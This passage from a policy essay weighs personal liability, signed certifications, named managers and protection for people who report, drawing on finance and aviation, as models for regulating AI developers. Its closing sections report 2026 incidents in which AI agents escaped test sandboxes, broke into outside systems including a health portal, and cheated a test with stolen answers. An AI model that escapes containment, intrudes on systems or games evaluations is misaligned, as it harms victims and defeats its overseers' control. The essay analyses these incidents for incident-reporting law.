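The evidence is weakest for the claim that personal liability works by itself. The reviews found no consistent effect from punishment alone, convictions rose in Britain when there were also other reasons for deaths to fall, and Australia's laws are too recent to judge. The German studies support the claim best, but most of the offenders they cover were probably not executives. None of this shows that the threat fails, because researchers have hardly ever observed a law that combined a serious prison term with a high chance that a senior manager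 would face trial.

There is better, though indirect, evidence that personal criminal liability works alongside inspection. Combined measures did best in the reviews, and managers in the vignette study were less willing to offend if they expected legal trouble. The criminal cases suggest how inspection and liability might reinforce each other. Prosecutors could show what Blankenship knew because inspectors had written up hundreds of violations and his staff had sent him the reports. In Parnell's case, they could use laboratory results to show what he knew. If nobody creates such records, an executive can sincerely say that nobody told her, and the chance of conviction in the deterrence formula falls towards zero.

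This is a reason not to rely on prison terms for AI developers before anyone inspects them. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let prosecutors charge a developer that lacked reasonable safeguards, but without routine audits, prosecutors would mostly learn about missing safeguards after an attack. An executive could therefore reasonably expect a shortcut to go unnoticed if it caused no incident. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would change that expectation even if Congress kept the penalties the same.

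A regulator such as HSE could test the combination without waiting for disasters. It would randomly divide 12,000 medium-sized workplaces in dangerous industries into four equal groups. Directors in the first group would receive a personal letter explaining that they could face prosecution and describing a recent prison sentence. The second group would be told to expect an inspection within three months, and then be inspected. The third would receive both the letter and the inspection, and the fourth neither. A year later, inspectors who didn't know which group a workplace belonged to would visit all of them and count serious hazards. Tax authorities have run similar experiments with letters to taxpayers.

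Suppose 40 percent of the untouched workplaces had a serious hazard. With 3,000 workplaces in each group, the regulator would very probably detect the effect of a letter that cut this to 35 percent. It would also have a good chance of detecting whether the effect was 5 percentage points larger where an inspection was coming. If the letter helped only in those workplaces, the threat of prosecution would need inspections to work. If it helped equally with and without them, lawmakers could treat the two as separate tools and choose whichever was cheaper.

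The letters would test how directors respond to a reminder of an existing law, and a new law with longer sentences might change their behavior more. To check that, the regulator could cite real cases with different penalties, so that some directors read about a suspended sentence and others about several years in prison. Directors of factories and building firms may respond differently from AI executives, and there are too few frontier developers to run the experiment on them. But if the threat of prison didn't get factory owners to make repairs such as fixing a guard rail, in a trial large enough to detect an effect, it would be a poor basis for an AI law that relied on prison alone.

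## What signed certifications and named managers changed in finance

Finance has come closer than any other industry to testing personal responsibility and controls together. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and since 2016, British banks have had to tell regulators which manager is responsible for what. Both duties were added to controls that auditors or officials already checked. Researchers know when each duty began, so they can look for changes around those dates.

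In the United States, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The bosses of both companies said they hadn't known about the frauds.

### What American officers sign

Section 302 of the act requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important falsehood. They also state that they are responsible for the company's controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this section in civil cases.

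Section 906 requires a shorter certificate. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to 20 years and $5 million if she does so wilfully.

Section 404 requires managers to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. One such control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must give its own opinion on those controls.

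The White House accord's layers of internal and outside checks look much like section 404, but Mascellino's account of it mentions no counterpart to sections 302 and 906. The executives signed a promise to set up controls, and none has to sign a later statement that the controls work. Whether this matters depends on what signed certifications have changed in finance.

### Testing the signature and the controls separately

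The best chance to study the effect of signatures alone came just before the act. On June 27, 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate. The order left the companies' controls unchanged, and most executives had to comply by August 14.

In a 2007 paper, Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual movement in share prices or trading when officers certified, or when they failed to. Investors may already have known which companies had doubtful accounts, and so learned nothing new from the signatures. Congress had also passed Sarbanes-Oxley two weeks before the deadline, so investors knew that officers would soon have to sign regularly.

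Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, got a different result for the roughly 40 banking groups covered by the order, whose shares rose when their chief executives signed. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, which may be why investors valued a signature more there. An AI developer's safety is at least as hard to judge from outside. But share prices reflect only what investors believed, and neither study can show whether the officers took more care.

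Peter Iliev's 2010 study separated the effect of Section 404's control reports and audits from that of the signed certificates. Section 404 applied from late 2004 to companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares. Smaller companies could wait until the end of 2007, and Congress later excused them from the outside audit. A company with $76 million of such shares is much like one with $74 million. The officers of both had to sign the same certificates, so any difference that emerged between them after 2004 probably came from the control reports and audits.

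Iliev found that companies subject to section 404 reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended. They also paid much more for their audits, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. Some companies avoided the rule by staying small. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported in 2009 that companies near the size cutoff invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. AI laws that start at $500 million in revenue could have a similar effect on developers just below that level.

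Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Surveys of people who worked with the act suggested that it had improved financial reporting. Its direct costs were substantial, especially for smaller companies, but fell as regulators changed how they applied it. According to *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014), a summary on the directors' liability blog The D&O Diary, most of the dire consequences critics had predicted never arrived, but it was hard to show that the act had done more good than harm. One reason is that most of its provisions applied to every listed American company at about the same time, which left few unaffected companies for comparison.

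EY (2017), which sells audits of companies' financial controls, credits the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with making restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published) less severe. The number of restatements rose until 2006 and then fell, but this trend is harder to interpret because effective audits will at first uncover more old mistakes.

### Moving the manipulation elsewhere

In 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied how companies adjust their profits. Suppose a company is $2 million short of the profit investors expect. It can change an estimate, for example by setting aside $8 million instead of $10 million for customers who won't pay. Or it can change what it does, for example by cancelling $2 million of research. The first method is dishonest if managers don't believe the new estimate. The second breaks no accounting rule, so an officer can truthfully certify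 the accounts, even if the research would have been worth far more than $2 million to the company.

Companies' manipulation of accounting estimates increased from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then dropped sharply. Manipulation through real business decisions had been declining but rose after 2002. Companies that only just met a profit target relied less on estimates and more on real decisions than similar companies had before the act. In a survey that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, about 80 percent of finance executives said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet a target.

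The timing is some evidence that the personal element helped. Control audits didn't begin until late 2004, so they can't explain a drop that began in 2002. The new certificates and longer prison sentences could explain it, but so could the publicity around Enron, the collapse of its auditor and a new regulator for audit firms, all of which arrived within about a year. The years before 2002 were also unusually bad, so some of the improvement may have been a return to normal.

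An AI developer could make the same kind of switch. Suppose its officers must certify what share of flagged sessions staff review within a day, and staff review 710 of the 1,000 sessions the software flags daily. The company could hire more reviewers, or it could make the software less sensitive so that it flags only 700. Staff would then review every flag on time and the certificate would be true, but 300 suspicious sessions a day would go unseen. To show this, the certificate would need to include the number of flags and any change to the settings, and even then the company could save money on something the certificate didn't mention.

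### Richard Scrushy and section 906

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion over several years. In 2003 Richard Scrushy, its founder and chief executive, became the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, and all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts, including false certification.

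Prosecutors in Scrushy's case had the difficult task of proving beyond reasonable doubt what he knew. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, which required less proof, held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

The certificates may still have helped to end the fraud. According to the SEC's complaint, senior officers worried about the August 2002 certification deadline raised the inflated profits that summer with Scrushy, the chief executive, and he agreed to stop insisting on them. Weston Smith, the finance chief who had signed that August, went to prosecutors the following March, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification, and received 27 months in prison. The officers just below Scrushy seem to have been more afraid of the consequences of signing than he was.

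Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley. An officer who knowingly signs false accounts has usually committed securities fraud too, and the same act raised the maximum sentence for that to 25 years, so a section 906 charge adds little. Prosecutors charged no head of a large American bank under section 906 over the 2008 financial crisis.

The SEC has brought civil cases over certificates more often. In 2014 it accused the chief executive of QSGI, a small computer-equipment company, of falsely claiming in a signed report that he had helped assess the company's controls. To bring that charge, the SEC needed to show only that he hadn't done what he signed for, and it didn't have to settle whether every control was adequate.

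### Britain's named managers

After the bank HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, British regulators fined and banned one executive, the former head of its corporate lending. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

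Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Each senior manager, such as the head of finance or the chair of the risk committee, needs a regulator's approval before starting. The firm must also file a statement of responsibilities for each manager and a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong, the regulator can use the statements to identify whom to question.

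Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for. When they delegate work, they must take reasonable steps to choose the right person and supervise the result. A separate provision, the Duty of Responsibility, lets a regulator act against a manager if the firm broke a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

"Certification" means something different here than in American law. Under the Certification Regime, firms confirm each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers, are fit for their jobs. The regime covers about 139,000 people, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

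### What the regulator found

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed firms and managers about the regime's first four years. Among those that responded, 94 percent of senior managers and 96 percent of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA warned against reading too much into a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates.

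Lindsay Reid pointed out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the 1,500 that the PRA regulates. The sample size is a minor problem, since 120 randomly chosen firms would give a figure within about four percentage points of the true one. A bigger problem is that the managers who answered needed the regulator's approval for their next job.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed bank employees, who had less reason to flatter the regulator. The share who agreed that senior leaders at their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the survey has no figure from before the regime began, and the mix of respondents changed as the Board's coverage widened.

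The evaluation gives better evidence about how firms work. Some firms reported proper handovers when a senior manager left, and clearer responsibilities on their boards. After meetings with a bank, PRA supervisors increasingly asked in writing for the name of the manager who would fix a particular problem. About 70 percent of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. A frontier developer could easily adopt these habits. For example, if its head of monitoring left for a competitor during an investigation, a written handover would show the successor which warnings were still open.

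Other results were weaker. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events after which they cut a responsible person's bonus, but the data didn't show that the regime had increased such cuts. Rules on bonuses had existed for some years before it. Firms must also tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years they did so 16 times for senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts, or roughly one report a year for every 2,200 posts. Senior managers may have rarely broken the rules, or firms may have preferred to let them leave quietly.

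The approval stage raises the same doubt. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and formally rejected none. It had not formally rejected any since the regime began. Firms withdrew 98 applications, and some of these were probably refusals in effect, because a firm can withdraw a struggling candidate before the regulator decides. Anyone judging a future clearance scheme for AI staff or models by its rejections would have to count withdrawals too.

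### Few cases against managers

The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and 2020, and the cases it had finished by then mostly concerned breaches of older rules. Sheen used a freedom of information request to show that the FCA had opened 34 investigations under the SM&CR and won one case (*SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*).

In 2020 the PRA could attribute the low numbers to the years that cases take to prepare, but that explanation is now less convincing. Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a law firm's review published in May 2026, found that regulators had still brought no cases under the Duty of Responsibility. According to the review, the regime was good at defining who was responsible but hadn't provided the clearer route to punishing individuals that Parliament wanted.

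Regulators have used the conduct rules instead. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That case and a later one, over a misleading letter to the FCA, concerned his own conduct rather than his management of a risk.

The case most relevant to AI began in April 2018, when the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure that TSB had properly checked that assurance. The PRA didn't need an agreed standard for safe computer migrations to find him at fault. A regulator could ask whether an AI developer's safety chief had checked a contractor's claim that it had finished testing a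 model.

Still, one modest fine five years after the event is a weak threat. Very few managers faced a serious chance of punishment, so if naming them made banks more careful, it probably did so by clarifying their responsibilities and making them fear a regulator's questions.

### Did good people stay away?

Before 2016, some people in the industry worried that outsiders would refuse senior jobs in banks. The PRA found that this early nervousness faded as managers got used to the regime. In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA approved 5,264, according to HM Treasury. When the Treasury asked firms for their views in 2023, one of their main complaints about appointments was that regulators took too long to approve them.

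These figures don't include people who never applied, and firms may have had to pay more to fill the posts. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang found that American companies paid their directors more and spent more on insuring them after Sarbanes-Oxley.

Several people the PRA consulted thought firms might be tempted to put forward candidates who resembled previous ones, to make approval easier. Firms must also ask previous employers for references covering six years, and they were nervous about hiring anyone whose references included a bad comment. An AI law with a similar rule on references could discourage developers from hiring a safety researcher whose last employer called her difficult because she had objected to a launch.

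This is fairly reassuring about a regime that relies on fines and bans and rarely imposes them, but we can infer little from it about how engineers would react to a 20-year prison sentence, which the Sanders–Casar bill would allow.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The law behind the British regime also made it a crime, from March 2016, for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took the decision, agreed to it or failed to stop it, knew it might cause the bank to fail, and acted in a way that fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. They must also prove that the decision caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

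Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone with the offence. The best-known British bank to fail since then is Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm, whose trouble began at its American parent. The Bank of England sold it to HSBC for £1 in March 2023.

The crime would probably be hard to prove even after a home-grown failure. In 2007 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN Amro, which helped bring RBS down a year later. If the law had existed then, prosecutors would have had to show that the purchase caused the failure, even though RBS also had too little capital and had made bad loans of its own. Defendants would have answered that the board had agreed to the deal and shareholders had voted for it. A defendant can also argue that other respected banks were taking the same risks.

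The crime may have deterred someone, but bank failures are too rare for any study to detect this. The Sanders–Casar offence would be easier to use in one respect, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the decision caused a disaster.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed halving the burden of the regime. It received 58 responses, many from firms that bear the cost. HM Treasury's reply, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), reports that a large majority wanted the annual certification of less senior staff removed from the statute. Large firms described doing thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority thought certification encouraged staff below the top level to feel personally accountable.

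The first changes took effect in April 2026 and mostly gave firms more time to file documents. The larger changes need a new law, and the government introduced a bill in May. On October 22 the regulators proposed to abolish the Certification Regime and to let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval if they notify the regulator. Those managers would still be under the Duty of Responsibility, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The consultation closes on January 22, 2027, and the regulators plan to change their rules in the second half of that year, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

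The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that the changes would cut this by about 53 percent. Ending certification would save £133 million of that, or nearly £1,000 a year for each person certified. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026) reports that regulators accept that lighter rules may increase risk. Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026) describes alternatives the FCA is still considering, such as keeping certification for a smaller group.

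The roles that would no longer need prior approval include the head of internal audit and the chair of the risk committee. In the White House accord, the internal checking team and the independent board committee do the same jobs. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. A bank has the most reason to choose badly when it appoints the person who checks its own controls, though a regulator may reasonably trust it to choose a head of marketing.

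After ten years, Britain is keeping the named managers and dropping the paperwork for everyone below them. An AI law could start with the same arrangement. If ten frontier developers each named ten managers, the law would cover 100 people.

### Australia

Australia introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in July 2018, and a broader version replaced it for all banks in March 2024. Banks must name accountable executives, who have to take reasonable steps to prevent problems. Banks must also defer part of these executives' pay, so that it can be reduced if they fail in that duty. The government had planned personal fines for executives but dropped them, so the main threats are lost pay and a ban from the industry.

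The Australian bank regulator reviewed the regime at three of the largest banks in 2020 and reported that responsibilities had become clearer. Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh of Macquarie University interviewed people in the industry and heard that executives had become more diligent. These findings agree with the British ones and have the same weakness, because they come mostly from the people whose behaviour is in question. No published study appears to show whether either regime made banks less likely to fail or to mistreat customers.

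### The effect of personal exposure alone

The best evidence that personal exposure changes how bankers behave comes from the nineteenth century. American husbands then traditionally gained control of their wives' property, so their creditors could take it. New England states changed this at different dates, but generally only for couples who married afterwards. A banker could lose his wife's property if his bank failed only if he had married before the change. Two men doing the same job in the same town might therefore have had very different amounts to lose.

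In a 2021 paper, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their own capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. The difference was greatest where the wives had brought a lot of property to the marriage.

This is closer to a test of personal liability on its own than anything in the record of Sarbanes-Oxley or the British regime, because the marriage laws didn't change how banks had to be run. But the bankers risked losing money, not going to prison, and the loss followed almost automatically when the bank failed, without a prosecutor having to prove what they knew. A modern executive has insurance, a company that pays her lawyers, and good odds of never facing a case. The study suggests that a nearly certain personal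 loss makes managers more cautious, which supports taking back bonuses after an accident much more than it supports a criminal offence that nobody is ever charged with.

In the modern regimes, more of the proven effect comes from controls than from signatures. Iliev compared firms whose officers all signed the same certificates and found that control reports and audits changed the firms' accounts. Nobody has isolated the signature's effect among firms with the same controls, although the fall in manipulated estimates from 2002 and the behaviour of HealthSouth's officers suggest that it had some effect.

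### What an AI officer could sign

Section 404 worked as quickly as it did because the SEC let companies assess their controls against an existing framework, which American accounting bodies had published in 1992. A new audit regulator issued detailed instructions for auditors in 2004, and replaced them with simpler ones in 2007 after companies complained about the cost. AI developers have neither an agreed framework nor an audit standard, and the first versions of both will probably need rewriting too.

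| What the officer signs | What a court could check it against | Would it work for AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| "These results are accurate" (sections 302 and 906) | In finance, accounting rules, invoices and bank balances; in AI, test logs | For test results, yes; for a claim that the model is safe, no |
| "Our controls work" (section 404) | A published framework and an audit standard | Only after someone writes both |
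| "I have told the auditor about every serious weakness I know of" (section 302) | Emails, meeting notes and staff reports | Yes |
| "I am responsible for monitoring" (Britain) | The filed statement and the company's own records | Yes |

The entries that would work now concern what the officer did or knew, so a court wouldn't have to decide how dangerous a model was. Regulators acted against QSGI's chief executive and TSB's chief information officer over what each had done or known.

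A company can certify its accounts truthfully and still be dangerous. Lehman Brothers' last annual report before it collapsed in 2008 included its auditor's opinion that its controls over financial reporting worked. Those controls were meant to keep the accounts accurate, but Lehman failed because of the risks it took. An AI developer could likewise accurately report test results that show a model is dangerous and release it anyway. The British approach goes further because it requires managers to take reasonable steps to control the business itself, as well as the reports about it.

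The most useful rule for an AI developer to borrow is section 302's requirement that officers tell the auditor about problems. Under it, the officer in the earlier example would have had to disclose that 29 of every 100 flags went unread, and it can be applied without agreement on what a safe model is. But an officer can disclose only the problems that staff report to her, so the certificate depends on engineers being willing to report them in writing.

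## Does the threat of prosecution stop people reporting problems?

An engineer who reports her own mistake in writing creates evidence against herself. If fear of prosecution keeps her quiet, her boss can truthfully certify that he knows of no problem, and the auditor has nothing to follow up. Aviation regulators have faced this difficulty for fifty years and have mostly dealt with it by protecting people who report.

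### The American bargain with pilots

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

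The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, and asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences.

Suppose a pilot drops below her assigned altitude by mistake and sends NASA a form describing what happened. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify her and return the strip with her name on it as a receipt. If the FAA learns of the incident from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within 10 days, broke the rule inadvertently, and had no other violation on record in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of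 competence, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This growth doesn't show how much the protection matters, because air traffic has also grown, online forms have made reporting easier, and airlines now forward reports from their own schemes. The FAA has never suspended the protection to test its effect.

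### What a just culture excludes

Safety specialists call the wider idea a "just culture". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines it as one that doesn't punish front-line staff for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

At an AI developer, a just culture would protect an engineer who mistyped a network setting and let an agent reach the internet, but not one who switched off the monitoring because it slowed her down. It is harder to judge an engineer who overlooked a gap that most of her colleagues would have seen. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis at Lund University in Sweden, concluded that Europeans can't realistically expect to agree on where to draw the line. The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and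 found that more people were reporting, but organisations had trouble applying the just-culture rules.

Aviation's just culture punishes recklessness and intentional wrongdoing but not ordinary negligence, so a criminal law on AI that required proof of recklessness could be compatible with a similar approach. The Hawley–Murphy bill would be less compatible, because it would make developers liable if they "had reason to know" that an agent could hack, and an engineer's written warning would help to prove that they did.

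### Denmark changes its law

In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association explained on national television that controllers didn't report their mistakes because they feared punishment, especially when they had let two aircraft get too close to each other. Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001.

The new law made reporting compulsory, and anyone who fails to report can be fined. It made reports confidential, so officials who leak one commit an offence. It also gave people who report within 72 hours immunity from prosecution and discipline. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions as accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, and drink or drugs. An employer can still retrain a controller or take her off duty if her report shows that she isn't competent, as long as the aim isn't to punish her.

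Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN, an international aviation safety network. These often-quoted figures aren't directly comparable, because the new law also required reports of smaller problems such as equipment failures. Reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Reports by pilots rose by more than 75 percent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

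The law introduced compulsion, confidentiality and immunity together, so we can't tell from the figures which of them worked. An earlier episode suggests that publicity can put people off reporting even when the penalties stay the same. In 1997 freedom-of-information rules forced the Danish regulator to release the contents of reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

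The reports also showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Reported cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The reporting rules stayed much the same in those years, so the improvement is probably real, though some pilots may have grown tired of reporting.

### After a prosecution

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Dutch prosecutors brought a criminal case, and the court found three controllers partly to blame but didn't punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, said controllers' incident reports then fell by half, Julian Moxon reported in *Flight International*.

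Eurocontrol's figure is the most direct one available on the effect of a prosecution, but it is weak evidence. Eurocontrol was campaigning for legal protection for controllers when it made the claim, and it gave a percentage without the number of reports behind it. Without that number, we can't tell whether the fall was due to chance, as a fall from 10 reports to 5 easily could be. The claim is still plausible, since Danish reports fell by as much after a milder shock.

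Evidence from medicine is more mixed. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old patient died. AOP's *Flight risk* (2018) describes how the case alarmed many doctors. Some said they would write less openly about their own errors. The number of incident reports in English hospitals kept rising, but that total is a poor measure of doctors' candour because nurses file most reports and many concern things like falls.

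RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, killed a patient in 2017 by giving her a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. Vaught admitted the error at once. The hospital dismissed her and settled with the family, but didn't tell state regulators how the patient had died, and officials found out from an anonymous tip. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. Prosecutors didn't charge the hospital. Nurses and hospital managers who followed the case would learn that a nurse who admits an error can be convicted, while a hospital that doesn't report one may go unpunished.

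*The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (Dekker, 2011), a review, reports that people in many industries see increasing prosecution as a threat to safety, and that efforts to limit it have been local and haphazard. The evidence makes it likely that prosecuting people for honest mistakes reduces voluntary reports, but nobody has measured the effect well. The evidence also concerns pilots, controllers and clinicians, who report their own errors. A chief executive mostly receives reports about other people's errors, so a law that threatened only her might not stop her engineers from reporting problems, though it could discourage her from asking them questions.

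### Punishing the cover-up

Lawmakers can address this problem by punishing concealment but not honest mistakes. The trade union Prospect reproduces an early example of this idea, a 1940 notice that promised workers building Hurricane fighter aircraft leniency for faults they revealed and warned of serious consequences for faults they hid.

Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, hid a data theft from the Federal Trade Commission while it was investigating an earlier breach at the company. He testified to the commission in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers told him they had stolen Uber data, including records of about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who find security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The hackers went on to break into another company.

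Uber's new chief executive disclosed the theft in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony, and the next year a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. Prosecutors never accused him of a crime for failing to keep the hackers out, so the case gives security chiefs no reason to fear reporting a hack.

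It would be harder to convict someone who hid an AI incident than it was to convict Sullivan. He could be guilty of concealing a felony because human hackers had committed one. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without anyone intending it, there may be no felony to conceal. Sullivan's obstruction charge also depended on an investigation already under way. Lying to federal officials is a crime, but saying nothing usually isn't, unless a law requires a report. Punishing people who conceal AI incidents therefore requires a clear legal duty to disclose them.

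The case against the software company SolarWinds shows how punishment can discourage candour. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its software updates, which about 18,000 customers received before the attack was discovered in December 2020. In 2023 the SEC brought a civil suit against the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud and weak controls. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations in which employees had described poor security, and contrasted them with the reassuring statement on the company's website.

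Other security chiefs warned the court that such cases would discourage staff from writing down problems. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about how the company described the attack after discovering it. He allowed the claim that the website statement was false to proceed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone.

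The cases against Sullivan and Brown create different incentives, though they are often cited together as a warning to security chiefs. A security chief can avoid a case like Sullivan's by disclosing the problem. She can avoid one like Brown's either by correcting the public statement or by stopping her staff from writing frank messages, and the second is easier. In a 2024 survey by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds of security chiefs said they worried about personal liability, but the survey didn't show whether they reported less as a result.

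### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents had done it. The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed, and later added a fourth. By late August, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had also announced serious failures to contain agents, according to LawAI (2026), a research institute on AI law.

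| Incident | How it came out | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a library of shared code, with hundreds of packages (May) | After the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI didn't report it to the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health portal (June) | After the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | The victim announced it, then OpenAI took responsibility | OpenAI told the AI Office |
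| Anthropic models enter outside systems | Anthropic searched its old test runs | Disclosed publicly, apparently without a legal duty |

The facts about OpenAI's reports to Europe come from LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The Australian case involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't tell the government straight away. Officials hadn't noticed the intrusion, so during the delay they couldn't check what the agent had seen or close the gap it had used. Data-breach laws don't solve this problem, because in Australia, as in California, the duty to notify falls on the organisation that holds the data, and the agent's owner may be the only one who knows about the breach.

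These cases give little support to any simple theory of why companies report. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack without immunity, but the victim had already made the attack public. Anthropic's first three cases suggest that companies may stay silent because they haven't looked for problems, as well as out of fear. KQED points out that a lack of disclosures from other developers, such as Google DeepMind and xAI, doesn't mean they had no incidents.

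### What the law required them to report

New York's loss-of-control category didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the rest of the definition of a critical safety incident, which California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

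OpenAI's agents arguably deceived the company by trying to pass a test with stolen answers. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception of the developer, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. (KQED reads the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.) Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited damage, far short of a catastrophe. They concluded the laws arguably required no report.

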